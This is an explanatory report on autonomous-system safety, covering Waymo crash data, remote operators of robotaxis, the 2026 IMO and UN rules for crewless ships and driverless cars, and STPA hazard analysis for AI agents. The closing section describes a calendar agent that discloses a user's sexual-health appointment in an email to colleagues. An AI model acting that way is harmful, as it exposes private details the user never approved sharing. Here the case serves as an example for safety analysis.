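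Robotaxis have better figures, nearly all of them about Waymo. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) used crash records to compare the company's cars in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin with human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury. The confidence interval for serious injuries runs from 39% to 99% fewer, which clearly indicates a reduction but leaves its size uncertain. The researchers worked for Waymo, although a journal reviewed the paper.

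Insurance claims provide a partial check, because an insurer loses money if it misjudges the risk. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo et al., 2024) used claims data from the insurer Swiss Re for 25.3 million miles of Waymo driving.

| Liability claims over 25.3 million miles | Waymo | Expected for human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | 78 | 88% fewer |
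| Bodily injury | 2 | 26 | 92% fewer |

Waymo and Swiss Re staff wrote this study, so it is not fully independent either. Claims also differ from crashes, since a car that somebody else hits may generate no liability claim against its owner. But the crash and claims records have different weaknesses and lead to the same conclusion, and the gap is too large for ordinary errors in the benchmarks to explain. On this evidence, Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do in the places where they operate. The cars have not yet driven far enough to compare deaths. Their 56.7 million miles (about 91 million kilometres) are less than a third of the distance needed in the earlier example of a fleet without a fatal crash.

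These figures would barely reflect the San Francisco failures, because a car that stalls at a dark junction without hitting anything adds nothing to a crash rate, even if it delays a fire engine. The Cruise accident would count as one injury crash whether or not the car had dragged the woman afterwards. The results also cover only one company's cars, software and remote staff. The best current statistics therefore describe a company that stayed in the business and exclude Cruise, whose robotaxi service General Motors stopped funding in December 2024.

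## The remote operator as a safeguard

A remote operator monitors, advises or controls an autonomous system from a distance. Most systems with nobody on board rely on remote operators. Waymo's crash record, for example, reflects the work of its remote staff as well as its software, though the company has not published how much those staff contribute. Before counting a remote operator as a safeguard, a company has to show that the operator can see the problem, has time to deal with it and will be free when it happens.

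### Monitoring, advice, approval and control

Remote jobs differ in what they demand of the person and of the communication link.

| Job | What the person does | Sight | Time | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Looks for vehicles in trouble | The condition of every vehicle, usually with video | Long quiet periods, then a quick reaction | Continuous, mostly from vehicle to centre |
| Advice | Answers a question or suggests a route | Enough of the scene to answer | Seconds or minutes, if the vehicle can wait safely | Some delay is tolerable |
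| Approval | Accepts or rejects an action the vehicle proposes | Anything that could make the action dangerous | As long as the vehicle can wait | The answer must arrive before the scene changes |
| Direct control | Steers, accelerates and brakes | A wide, continuous view with a sense of distance | Fractions of a second | Short, steady delay in both directions, and a fallback if the link fails |

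An operator who approves a machine's actions has to notice what the machine missed, which can require more information than the machine sent. For example, the Tokyo controllers who restored power to a derailed train could not see its wheels. Many developers of AI agents rely on approval because it takes one click and can look like the operator's easiest job.

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies how their remote staff work. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) states that Aurora's staff can only advise its driverless trucks. A truck follows a suggestion only if its software finds a safe way to do so. If no answer comes, the truck is designed to make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) likewise describes staff who answer requests and do not watch the cars continuously. This spares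 them constant monitoring, which is tedious and which people do badly. But an empty car will not request help if its software fails to detect a problem.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why people are bad at this kind of work. She wrote mainly about industrial plants where a computer ran the process and a person took over when something went wrong. Designers automated whatever they could and left the operator with the rest, which was usually the hardest part.

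She argues that skills fade without use, so a person who rarely takes over will do it clumsily, and at a moment when the process probably needs unusual skill. Decisions also depend on a mental picture of what the process is doing, which takes time to build, so someone who has to act at once must do so on very little information. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build this picture.

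A remote operator cannot be relied on to spot rare faults by watching a display. Bainbridge cited experiments from around 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective watch for more than about half an hour when little was happening. An alarm therefore has to detect the faults, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. And if a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than people, a person cannot reliably check those decisions as they happen.

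Her remedies depend on how quickly a failure develops. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should do it automatically. A person can handle a failure that leaves several minutes to think. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, they should not build the process.

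The paper argues from other people's studies, not from an experiment of its own, but it fits current practice well. If a Waymo car stops in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, a specialist can use a remote tool to move it fully onto the shoulder at 2 mph. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, nobody has used the tool outside training. This suggests the cars seldom need it, but it also means the specialists have no experience of using it in real incidents.

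### What experiments have measured

Earlier research cited by Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) found that visually distracted drivers need about seven seconds to regain awareness of the traffic around them. A car travelling at 15 metres per second covers 105 metres in that time. Mutzenich (2022) considers it inevitable that remote operators will be less aware than someone in the vehicle, so they probably need more than seven seconds.

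*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a 2019 study suggesting that a signal delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The senator's staff found no research or federal standard that sets a limit on delay for remote advice. If the picture and the command together take 300 milliseconds to arrive and the operator takes a second to react, a car at 15 metres per second travels 19.5 metres before it begins to brake, including 4.5 metres due to the signal delay. At 10 mph, the total is less than 6 metres. If the car is standing at a blocked junction, the delay does no harm unless the scene changes before the operator's answer arrives.

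In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, Bogg and Birrell (2026) tested monitoring by itself. They asked 24 people to watch three, five, seven and nine simulated vehicles in separate 15-minute trials and to refer any stuck vehicle to an imaginary colleague. The screen showed a video feed, a short message, a timer for stops and a coloured border for each vehicle. Each vehicle met a situation that might call for help about once every ten minutes, so a person watching nine vehicles had 13 or 14 such situations to judge in a trial.

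Stewart Birrell concluded that five vehicles per person kept the operation efficient without overwhelming anyone, according to Coventry University, where both researchers work. With only three vehicles, some participants intervened too often, according to Mechtraveller's *How many autonomous vehicles can one person safely monitor remotely?*

The vehicle's message influenced participants most. When it requested help, they gave it 92% of the time, and when it did not, they left the vehicle alone 94% of the time. The second figure suggests that a monitor adds little protection against a vehicle that misjudges its own situation, although it is not a rate of missed problems, since many of those stops needed no help.

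In some cases the researchers left out the amber border that normally appeared once a vehicle had been stationary for ten seconds. They expected people to miss more problems without it, but people intervened more, whether or not the vehicle needed help. People had apparently taken the border as a sign that the vehicle was waiting for a reason, which prevented needless interventions but also some useful ones.

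The limit of five vehicles applies to a narrow task. The trials lasted half as long as Bainbridge says people can stay attentive, so they could not measure the loss of vigilance. Participants also did not have to solve the problems they found. If each of five vehicles needed three minutes of help every ten minutes, helping them would take one and a half people, not counting monitoring.

### Staffing for the worst hour

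Suppose a company runs 20 vehicles, and each needs three minutes of help every two hours. That is an hour of work every two hours, so one operator would be busy half the time. If an outage makes each vehicle need the same help every ten minutes, the company would need at least six operators.

| | Normal service | Outage |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per hour | 10 | 120 |
| Minutes of work per hour | 30 | 360 |
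| People needed to do the work | 0.5 | 6 |

Six operators is a minimum, and is enough only if requests arrive evenly and nobody takes a break. If all 20 vehicles request help at once, the last one waits 57 minutes with a single operator and nine minutes with six.

Average demand barely reflects the problem. If the outage lasts two hours a month, the monthly average rises only from 0.5 people to 0.52. A manager who staffs by the average would keep one operator and see a comfortable margin in every monthly report.

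Few companies will pay five extra people to sit idle for the rest of the month, and by Bainbridge's argument they would lose their skill. A company could instead bring in trained staff from other jobs or limit the number of vehicles. If it can find only two operators during an outage, it can support six vehicles. According to its letter to Markey, Zoox tracks how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, makes fewer robotaxis available, brings in more staff or transfers work to another centre. These measures suit a gradual rise in demand better than a sudden one like the one during the San Francisco power cut, when the cars that needed help were already on the road.

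### What companies disclosed

At a Senate hearing on 4 February 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, confirmed that some of the company's remote staff work in the Philippines. "They provide guidance. They do not remotely drive the vehicles," he said, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo admits its robotaxis call Filipino 'response agents' for help* (2026). The table combines the seven companies' letters with their later answers to Markey's office.

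| Company | Where remote staff work | Authority | One-way delay (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | Advice | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Michigan | Advice and approval | 100–140, at worst 500 |
| Motional | Nevada | Advice and approval | 300 from the vehicle, 80 to it |
| Nuro | United States | Advice | 200 |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Advice, and direct control up to 10 mph | Not disclosed |
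| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | Advice, plus the unused 2 mph tool | 150 from the US, 250 from abroad |
| Zoox | United States | Advice | At worst 333 |

Tesla describes direct control as a last resort for moving a car out of a bad position, and an operator can take over only at 2 mph or less. Delay matters more for direct control than for any other job in the table, so Tesla's delay is the most important missing figure.

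Markey objects to Waymo's overseas staff partly because their link is slower. The extra 100 milliseconds would matter if they drove the cars remotely, but Waymo says they take seconds on average to answer, so their thinking time matters far more. Markey's concerns about cybersecurity and driving licences are stronger. Waymo trains its staff in the Philippines on local American road rules but does not require them to hold an American licence.

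Only Waymo gave a number of staff, about 70 on duty at any time for some 3,000 vehicles. That is 11,760 hours of work a week for about 400,000 weekly trips, or at most 106 seconds of staff time per trip on average. This rules out continuous remote driving, but if an exchange takes 20 seconds, staff could still help five times on every trip. The numbers therefore don't prove that the cars handle the vast majority of situations alone, although Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* takes them as proof.

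None of the seven companies disclosed how often its vehicles get help. Waymo and May Mobility called the figure confidential. Waymo also said that requests per mile had fallen and that its cars resolve most requests before anyone answers. Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%, but these percentages don't show how many requests there were. Without the usual and peak rates, nobody outside the companies can check whether they have enough staff.

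A regulator could set a fixed ratio instead. Human Progress says China long required roughly one remote operator for every three vehicles and has since relaxed the rule. A ratio is easy to check, but the right one depends on how many vehicles might need help at once. On 31 March 2026, Markey's office announced that he had asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to investigate and was preparing a bill covering remote staff's location and qualifications, signal delay, and reporting. The announcement did not mention staffing for a surge in requests for help.

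### A wrong answer about a school bus

All seven companies told Markey that their vehicles would not follow dangerous advice. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered no, and the car drove past the bus, according to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

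Markey's office asked whether the agent lacked an American licence or saw an outdated picture. The agent was in Michigan, so being overseas does not explain the error. A short delay in the picture probably does not explain it either, because the car had already been standing there while other vehicles went by. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

The case shows that a vehicle cannot always reject bad advice. If an agent suggests a path and a cyclist enters it, the car can detect the cyclist and wait. In Austin, the agent was answering a question the software had not settled itself, so the software had little basis for overruling the answer. The car had correctly stopped, and the agent's reply removed that protection. A safer design would let one person order a vehicle to wait but require a second confirmation before it passes a possible school bus. That would slow traffic and add to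 the staff's work, so a company would have to reserve it for a few serious hazards.

### How much credit to give

Supporters of remote staff argue that no list of safeguards can replace human judgement. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a response to Bainbridge's theme, calls human variability an "indispensable asset" without which few of the usual safety measures would work. TRL (2021), a British transport research organisation, expects even mature automated vehicles to need people when systems fail, when conditions fall outside the operating envelope and when passengers need support. Bainbridge thought written procedures could never cover every event, and found it ironic that companies trained operators to follow instructions and then relied on their intelligence.

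The opposing argument is that companies give this judgement more credit than the evidence supports. Suppose a safety case assumes that a remote operator handles 95% of requests correctly and in time. In the hypothetical outage, one operator can handle at most one request in six, so the success rate falls to about 16%. The operator is as competent as before, but the 95% assumption holds only when few requests arrive at once. The Coventry results and the Austin case also raise doubts about whether the operator provides an independent check even when free.

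A remote operator should count as a safeguard when the vehicle can detect that it needs help and wait somewhere harmless, and when the operator can see what matters, has the authority to act and is not handling many other calls. The operator should count for little or nothing when harm develops within seconds, when someone must notice a problem that raised no alarm, or when one event affects the whole fleet.

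In January 2026, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph in Santa Monica braked but hit a child near a school, causing minor injuries. A remote agent in Michigan then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. A person was well suited to that work, because an emergency dispatcher may ask questions that nobody programmed the car to answer. But no agent could have done the braking, because at that speed a car travels about 53 metres in the seven seconds a distracted driver needs just to understand the scene.

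## The 2026 rules for crewless ships and driverless cars

Remote operators usually have more time to react to danger with ships than with cars. A cargo ship in open water may be several minutes from the nearest hazard, while a robotaxi in a city is often only seconds away. The international rules adopted for each in 2026 differ in a similar way. In May the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted a code for autonomous and remotely operated ships that puts a human master in charge of each one. In June the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body where countries agree on technical rules for cars, adopted rules that allow a car to drive with no human ready to take over. Both mostly state what the builder has to achieve and leave the method open.

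### Legal status

IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) contains the full text of the International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code). The code is voluntary and covers cargo ships under SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea. It excludes warships and high-speed craft. It applies function by function, so a ship with a full engine-room crew can still need approval for an autonomous bridge.

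The car rules consist of two parallel texts because countries certify cars in different ways. Under a 1958 agreement, an authority approves a type of vehicle and other member countries recognise the approval. A 1998 agreement, whose members include the United States, produces global technical regulations that each country then brings into its own law. Members are expected to start that process for all or part of a regulation, and to explain in writing if they cannot adopt it, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026).

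| Text | Adopted | Status | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASS Code | May 2026 | Voluntary, in effect since 1 July 2026 | A mandatory code, expected in force on 1 January 2032 |
| UN Regulation No. 185 (1958 agreement) | Forum vote in June 2026 | Draft, open to objections | In force in late January 2027 at the earliest |
| Global technical regulation (1998 agreement) | 24 June 2026 | Established in the UN's registry | National law, country by country |

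The United Nations (2026) sent member countries formal notice of the car regulation, draft Regulation No. 185, on 30 July, and they have six months to respond. If more than one-fifth object, the regulation fails. UN News (2026), however, reported that it would enter into force in roughly a month.

Twelve parties, including China, the EU and the United States, voted for the global regulation, and Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained, according to *ADS* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. The American regulator has since invited comments, until 31 July 2027, on voluntary guidance about some of the same subjects (GlobalAutoRegs). Binding American rules based on the global text therefore seem unlikely soon.

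The forum also amended about ninety existing UN vehicle regulations so they can apply to automated vehicles, including those without the usual driver controls, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*.

### From a goal to a safeguard

Each chapter in the last part of the MASS Code states a goal and breaks it into functional requirements. Some requirements also have "expected performances", which describe what would satisfy them. The chapter on fire shows all three levels, with an invented design added at the end.

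| Level | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal | Fire-safety systems are effective |
| Functional requirement | The ship can detect, confirm and locate a fire |
| Expected performances | Detection and confirmation are independent; a second alarm sounds if nobody acknowledges the first |
| Builder's design (invented) | Smoke detectors, with heat sensors on a separate circuit to confirm |

The second alarm is a sensible response to an emergency call that nobody answers. It sounds at the control stations and throughout the ship, although on an empty ship only the alarm at the control stations can help.

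Other chapters stop at the second level. The connectivity chapter requires the link between ship and shore to keep its capacity after any single failure, but it gives no expected performances and no figure for acceptable delay. The builder and the flag state (the country where the ship is registered) must agree on that figure.

The builder starts with an operating concept, a document that describes the ship, its work and the people involved. In a separate summary, the builder divides every task between people and machines in normal, abnormal and emergency situations. The summary resembles the metro standard's list of driver functions, except that each builder writes its own. It should also let the flag state estimate the human operators' workload, which no metro table does.

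### Losing the radar in fog

A hypothetical small cargo ship carries containers along a coast with nobody on board. It has one radar, several cameras and a receiver for AIS, the system through which larger ships broadcast their positions. A master supervises it from a remote operations centre, IMO's term for a control centre.

The operating concept sets out the ship's operating envelope, the conditions in which the whole ship can run safely. Under the MASS Code, each system or function also has its own operational design domain, a term carmakers often use instead for the limits of the whole automated driving system. For example, the cameras' domain might require two kilometres of visibility, while the radar's might include fog. Each system should be able to detect when it has left its domain.

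Suppose the envelope allows 10 knots as long as at least one sensor can detect a small boat two kilometres away. AIS does not count as such a sensor, because many small boats do not broadcast AIS signals.

| Event | Sensors that still meet the requirement | State of the ship | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather, everything working | Radar, cameras | Normal | None |
| Radar fails in clear weather | Cameras | Degraded | Alert for loss of redundancy; the voyage continues |
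| Fog, with the radar working | Radar | Degraded | Alert; the voyage continues |
| Radar fails in fog | None | Outside the envelope | Fallback state: slow to 3 knots, leave the shipping lane, anchor |
| The anchor does not hold | None | Beyond the fallback state | Contingency plan: call a tug, warn nearby ships |

A radar failure that is a nuisance in clear weather becomes an emergency in fog. A designer who analysed only the radar would miss this difference, so the IMO distinguishes a system outside its domain from a ship outside its envelope.

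A ship that has left its envelope and not yet reached a fallback state is in an "unsafe state" under the code. The code sets no limit on how long this state may last, and it can last several minutes. For example, a ship that needs 800 metres to stop from 10 knots takes about three and a half minutes to slow to 3 knots and covers about 730 metres on the way. If its cameras can cover only 200 metres in fog, then for most of those 730 metres the ship could not stop within the distance its cameras cover.

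Two changes to the design would help. A 5-knot speed limit in fog would let the ship stop within the range of its cameras even if the radar failed, because stopping distance grows with the square of the speed and is 200 metres at 5 knots. Voyages would be slower, however. With a second radar, the failure of one would leave the ship only in a degraded state, but this would require more equipment.

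Slowing down also does little to prevent collisions with other ships. One approaching head-on at 10 knots would close the last 200 metres in about 30 seconds. IMO says a fallback state should avoid harm to other ships and not create an intolerable risk. If the risk assessment shows a need, the ship should have more than one independent fallback available at any time, such as using its engines to hold position where the water is too deep to anchor.

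A ship that leaves the shipping lane without radar repeats the mistake of the Cruise car that pulled over without knowing what was in its path. The MASS Code partly guards against this. The builder has to define testable conditions for entering each fallback state, and the ship's official record has a column for them. But a builder could enter only a trigger, such as "radar lost in fog", and leave out the essential check of whether a boat is lying between the ship and the anchorage, so the flag state would have to ask about that check.

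The terms are not entirely consistent. In one chapter, reduced performance inside the envelope is a degraded state, but in the chapter on system design, operating at a "reduced performance level" is a fallback state. A builder and a flag state could therefore classify the same event differently, which matters because a fallback state has to pass its own risk assessment.

### Layers in proportion to the risk

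The IMO expects the risk assessment to cover both single failures and foreseeable events that affect several systems at once. The safeguards should consist mainly of independent layers, including fallback states, and the number of layers should be proportionate to the risk. A second radar on the same mast and power supply as the first would be a poor layer, since one electrical fault could disable both.

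The code does not specify how many layers a given risk needs or how often each may fail. It refers builders to several methods, including STPA and the integrity levels of IEC 61508, but does not require any of them. Two flag states could therefore accept different numbers of layers for identical ships.

The code deals better with events that affect several ships. Any abnormal situation involving more than one ship has to raise an alarm, which would help a control centre when a network failure strands a fleet. Adding a second ship to a centre approved to control one may require a review of the original assumptions. If Waymo had done a review each time its fleet grew, it might have seen sooner that its confirmation checks could cause a backlog. A centre that controls several ships also needs a staffing plan, approved by every country that issued a crewing document for one of those ships. The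 code still sets no maximum number of ships for one operator.

### A human master for every ship

Every ship has exactly one responsible master at a time, who must have the means to intervene. The master may work from shore unless anyone is on board, in which case the master must be on board too. Several masters can take turns during a voyage, and each needs enough time to understand the situation before taking over.

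The controls for overriding the autonomous navigation system should be simple, independent of that system and able to take effect immediately. They need to be independent because an override that runs through the system's own computer would not work if that computer failed.

The demands on people are harder to meet. IMO wants crew and remote operators to be "always" able and prepared to take over autonomous functions without risk to the task. Bainbridge argued that skills and attention fade, which suggests that nobody can promise this after hours of uneventful monitoring. IMO also wants them to have "ample time", which depends more on the situation than on the builder. In the fog example, the master has the same blank radar screen as the ship's computer and cannot look out of a window. The master can still help by phoning a harbour authority or choosing a safer anchorage, but the ship has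 to slow down by itself.

Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, argues from a draft of the code that requiring human oversight seems to contradict the definition of an autonomous ship, and doubts that a completely autonomous function can exist under the code. The final text defines autonomous equipment as equipment that determines its own actions under specified conditions, and a person can supervise such equipment without making each decision. Friedman also worried about minimum crewing on board, but this is less of a concern now because the final code lets remote operators fill the required positions.

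Another, stronger objection from Friedman is that the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea describes marine pollution as something people cause, so it is unclear how it would apply to a spill caused by an autonomous system alone. Keeping a master who is always responsible makes it easier to attribute the spill to someone, as Friedman partly concedes. This is a legal reason to keep a master even where the master could not have prevented the accident.

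Rescue is the hardest part of a crew's work to replace. A master must still help people in distress at sea, so each ship needs a rescue plan. Its rescue equipment has to work without a crew, and anyone who gets on board must be able to talk to the control centre. Someone strong enough to climb a ladder could use such equipment, but an unconscious person in the water probably could not. The code leaves that problem to each ship's plan.

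### How a carmaker gets approval

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's representative told the forum that the UN rules for cars rely more on the manufacturer's safety management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks.

The safety management system is how the company finds hazards, assigns responsibility and acts on problems. The rules require audits of it, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. An audit can examine things that a test drive cannot, such as whether near-miss reports reach someone with the authority to stop a software release. In Yokohama, an auditor who asked each company who was responsible for the whole train would have found the disagreement before anyone built the train.

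The safety case is the same kind of argument that UL 4600 requires, but here the manufacturer has to submit it. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the January draft had no single performance figure that every car must reach. The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads, according to a summary of the global regulation in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

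Simulation is the only practical way to try thousands of rare situations, so the authority needs to know how far to trust it. The draft guidance accompanying the rules includes a framework for judging a simulator's credibility (GlobalAutoRegs (2026)). The basic check is to repeat some simulated runs in the real world. Suppose a simulated car stops before a pedestrian in all 1,000 runs on a wet road, but on a wet track the real car stops up to 1.5 metres farther on than predicted. If the simulated car had less than 1.5 metres to spare in 40 runs, the manufacturer can count only 960 as passes.

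The authority can also run its own confirmatory tests. Under a European Commission proposal for the guidance, the assessor may choose scenarios inside, at the edge of or outside the operating envelope, and may run them in simulation. Tests outside the envelope are useful because the car has to recognise that it should not be driving there.

### Normal, critical and failure situations

The guidance divides the required behaviour into three kinds of situation. The examples and responses here are invented.

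| Situation | Example | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Joining a busy motorway | Merge without unreasonably disrupting traffic |
| Critical | A child runs out between parked vans | Brake or steer to avoid the child, or at least hit them more slowly |
| Failure | A front sensor stops working | Enter a fallback state |

The drafters now call the fallback state for cars a "mitigated risk condition". This is more accurate than the older "minimal risk condition", because a car stopped in a motorway lane is not at minimal risk.

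Britain proposed guidance on what counts as disrupting traffic. Under the proposal, it is normal for other drivers to have to adjust their speed when a car merges or slows for a light. The robotaxis stuck at dark junctions in San Francisco would be a harder case, because each stop was cautious by itself but together they blocked the streets.

Another British proposal covers instructions from police and other road-safety staff, such as an order to pull over or avoid a road. The driving system needs a strategy for detecting and following these instructions, but the manufacturer can also rely on remote staff or let the officer drive the car.

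This proposal makes the gap in the rules on remote assistance more awkward. The drafting group listed remote assistance as a topic for future work because the original texts do not address it. A manufacturer could therefore rely on remote staff for part of a driver's work under rules that contain little about the staff's training, numbers or communication link. The MASS Code requires surveys and a certificate for the centre that does the equivalent work for ships.

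Some automated features have a "fallback user", a person who takes over when the system cannot continue. The drafting group had not fully explored how fallback differs between the two classes of feature in the rules, so it recommended leaving out an explanation.

### Evidence and reports

A proposal from the engineering association SAE would require the manufacturer to explain any collision the system has during testing before approval. If the system helped cause the collision, the manufacturer would also have to show how it dealt with the cause in the final version.

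The Commission's proposal on fallback tests is weaker because it encourages manufacturers to justify the number of tests they run but removes references to statistical methods for choosing that number. A company could therefore give a plausible reason for running far too few tests, such as the 30 in the example from Shinde and colleagues. A separate proposal on tests with human participants does encourage companies to show how they calculated the number, and says the participants should not all be engineers.

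After approval, manufacturers have to monitor their vehicles and report certain events. A data recorder in the car stores safety-relevant information. Some reporting thresholds depend on the triggers in existing crash recorders, and associations of carmakers and suppliers warned that several of these triggers are unreliable signs of a crash in heavy vehicles. The associations have an interest in lighter duties, but their technical point is plausible because a truck can brake hard many times a day without hitting anything. Missed incidents are more worrying than false alarms. A car that stops in front of a fire engine may not set off any crash trigger, so authorities need a separate threshold for long stoppages.

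SAE also proposed that a performance problem should count as an unreasonable risk only when analysis of its frequency and severity shows that it presents one. This test is circular, so it specifies what the manufacturer should analyse but not how the authority should decide when a risk is unreasonable.

### The two sets of rules compared

| Question | MASS Code | UN car rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the safeguards? | The builder or owner, in agreement with the flag state; the code fixes a few, such as an independent override | The manufacturer, which defends the choice in a safety case |
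| Must a human be able to take over? | Yes, a master on board or ashore | Only for some automated features |
| What counts as safe enough? | The level of safety expected of a conventional ship | Driving at least as well as a competent human, with no unreasonable risk |
| What happens after approval? | Regular surveys, more after major changes, and logs on request | Monitoring and reporting by the manufacturer |

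IMO's safety test resembles the French GAMAB principle, and crewless ships could pass it while putting people on other vessels at greater risk. Suppose a group of conventional ships causes ten deaths a decade among its own crews and two among people on other vessels. Crewless replacements might cause no deaths on board and six on other vessels. Total deaths would fall by half, but the danger to fishermen and yacht crews would triple. One of the code's objectives is that ships should coexist without harming each other, which should rule this out, provided the flag state counts the two groups separately.

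The comparison with a competent driver is stricter than the comparison with ordinary crash rates that Waymo has mostly used, because those rates include crashes by drunk and distracted drivers. It is also harder to apply, because nobody keeps separate crash statistics for competent drivers. The manufacturer has to estimate what a competent driver would have done in each situation.

The car rules rely more on manufacturers' own reports than the ship rules do, since ship surveys depend on inspectors. A flag state can inspect a few dozen crewless ships each year, but no authority can inspect every robotaxi. Reports also give more information about what happens between inspections. The MASS Code requires ships to keep logs for at least 30 days and hand them over on request, but it does not require routine reports of fallback events, so a ship could enter its fallback state every week without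 the flag state learning of it until the next annual survey.

### Judging someone else's argument

The case for rules based on outcomes is strongest where designs differ and change quickly. Requiring every crewless ship to carry two radars would have solved the problem in the fog example. But it could also lock in radar after something better came along, and it would not help a ship whose two radars shared a power supply. The associations of carmakers and suppliers praise the UN rules for leaving room for innovation. They would benefit from that freedom, but detailed rules written in 2015 would have covered few of the hazards that robotaxis have since revealed.

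The objection is that an authority then has to judge a long technical argument written by the company that knows the system best. Suppose a safety case has 3,000 pieces of evidence and an assessor needs an hour to check each. One person would need nearly two years to check them all, and the company may update its software every month. If the assessor instead checks 100 pieces at random and 1% of the evidence is wrong, the chance of finding at least one error is about 64%. If only one piece is wrong, the chance falls to about 3%. Sampling can expose a careless company, but it would probably miss a single serious error like the broken-wire fault in Yokohama.

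The UN texts set competence requirements for approval authorities. In reply to a question from Switzerland, Britain said these apply only to the authority that grants an approval, not to those in other countries that receive it (GlobalAutoRegs). This avoids repeating the work, but a mistake by one authority can affect every country that recognises its approvals. Manufacturers may also be tempted to apply to the least demanding authority. Shipowners have a similar choice, since they can often register a ship in a country other than their own. However, a ship that changes flag loses its MASS certificate, and the new flag state must satisfy itself that the ship qualifies before issuing another.

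Flag states may delegate certification to a recognised organisation, which can provide expertise that a small country lacks. But the builder and the flag state agree on the criteria for judging the ship, so a flag state with little expertise could accept weak criteria and then find that the ship meets them.

A few fixed minimums would reduce the load without prescribing a design. Rules could limit how long a ship may remain in an unsafe state, or require every control centre to pass a test in which several vehicles call for help at the same time. China told the forum's working party that its national rules would build on the global text with more detailed provisions. IMO plans to gather experience with the voluntary code before making a version mandatory, and its road map allows for a later date if that version is not ready. The data would be most useful if flag states recorded every entry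 into a fallback state, because serious accidents on so few ships will probably be too rare to show which limits are needed.

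## Hazard analysis applied to AI agents

The rules for ships and cars deal with machines that can hit something. An AI agent can also do a person's work without anyone checking each step, though it usually doesn't move anything physical. The person it replaces may have prevented harm in ways that nobody wrote down. Several research groups have therefore applied a hazard analysis method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to AI agents.

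### What a calendar agent does

There is no agreed definition of an AI agent, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA).

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a calendar agent that resolves clashes between appointments. It has one tool to list all events, another to change an event and a third to send an email. A language model runs the agent in a loop. The model plans a step, calls a tool, reads the output and plans the next step from everything it has read so far.

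In one scenario, a user adds an appointment at noon the next day for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease. The agent reports that the appointment conflicts with a work meeting with Bob and asks whether to move the meeting to 3 p.m. The user agrees, and the agent notifies the user's colleagues in an email that discloses the appointment.

No tool broke and nobody attacked the agent, so a part-by-part method such as FMEA would have found little. A human assistant would probably have left the reason out of the email without being told. The Helsinki researchers found metro drivers doing similar unlisted work. The user approved the new time but not the wording of the email.

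### STPA step by step

Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) divides the method into four steps, beginning with the losses that the people affected want to prevent, such as deaths, damage or a leak of sensitive information. Analysts then define the hazards, which are system states that lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. A hazard has to be something the designers can influence, so a nuclear plant's release of radioactive material is a hazard, but the wind that carries it to a city is not.

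For the calendar agent, one loss is the user's privacy, and the hazard is an email containing details the recipient has no right to see. Reversing the hazard gives the constraint that emails must not contain such details. Leveson and Thomas advise keeping to about seven to ten hazards at this stage, because a long list makes it harder to see what is missing.

Analysts next draw a diagram of who controls what, with arrows pointing down for control actions and up for feedback. The table shows a simple version for the calendar agent.

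| Controller | Controls | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Agent | Makes a request, approves a change, grants access | The agent's questions and reports |
| Agent | Calendar | Changes an event | The list of events |
| Agent | Email service | Sends an email | Replies and notices of failed delivery |

One gap is already visible. The user gets no feedback on the text of an email before it goes out.

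The third step is to ask when each control action would be unsafe. The handbook illustrates the four types of unsafe control action with an aircraft's automatic brakes. The calendar examples here are invented.

| Type | Aircraft brakes | Calendar agent |
|---|---|---|
| Missing when needed | No braking after landing | The agent moves a meeting and tells nobody |
| Given when harmful | Braking during a normal take-off | The agent emails private details to a colleague |
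| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | Braking too long after touchdown | The agent announces a new time before the user agrees |
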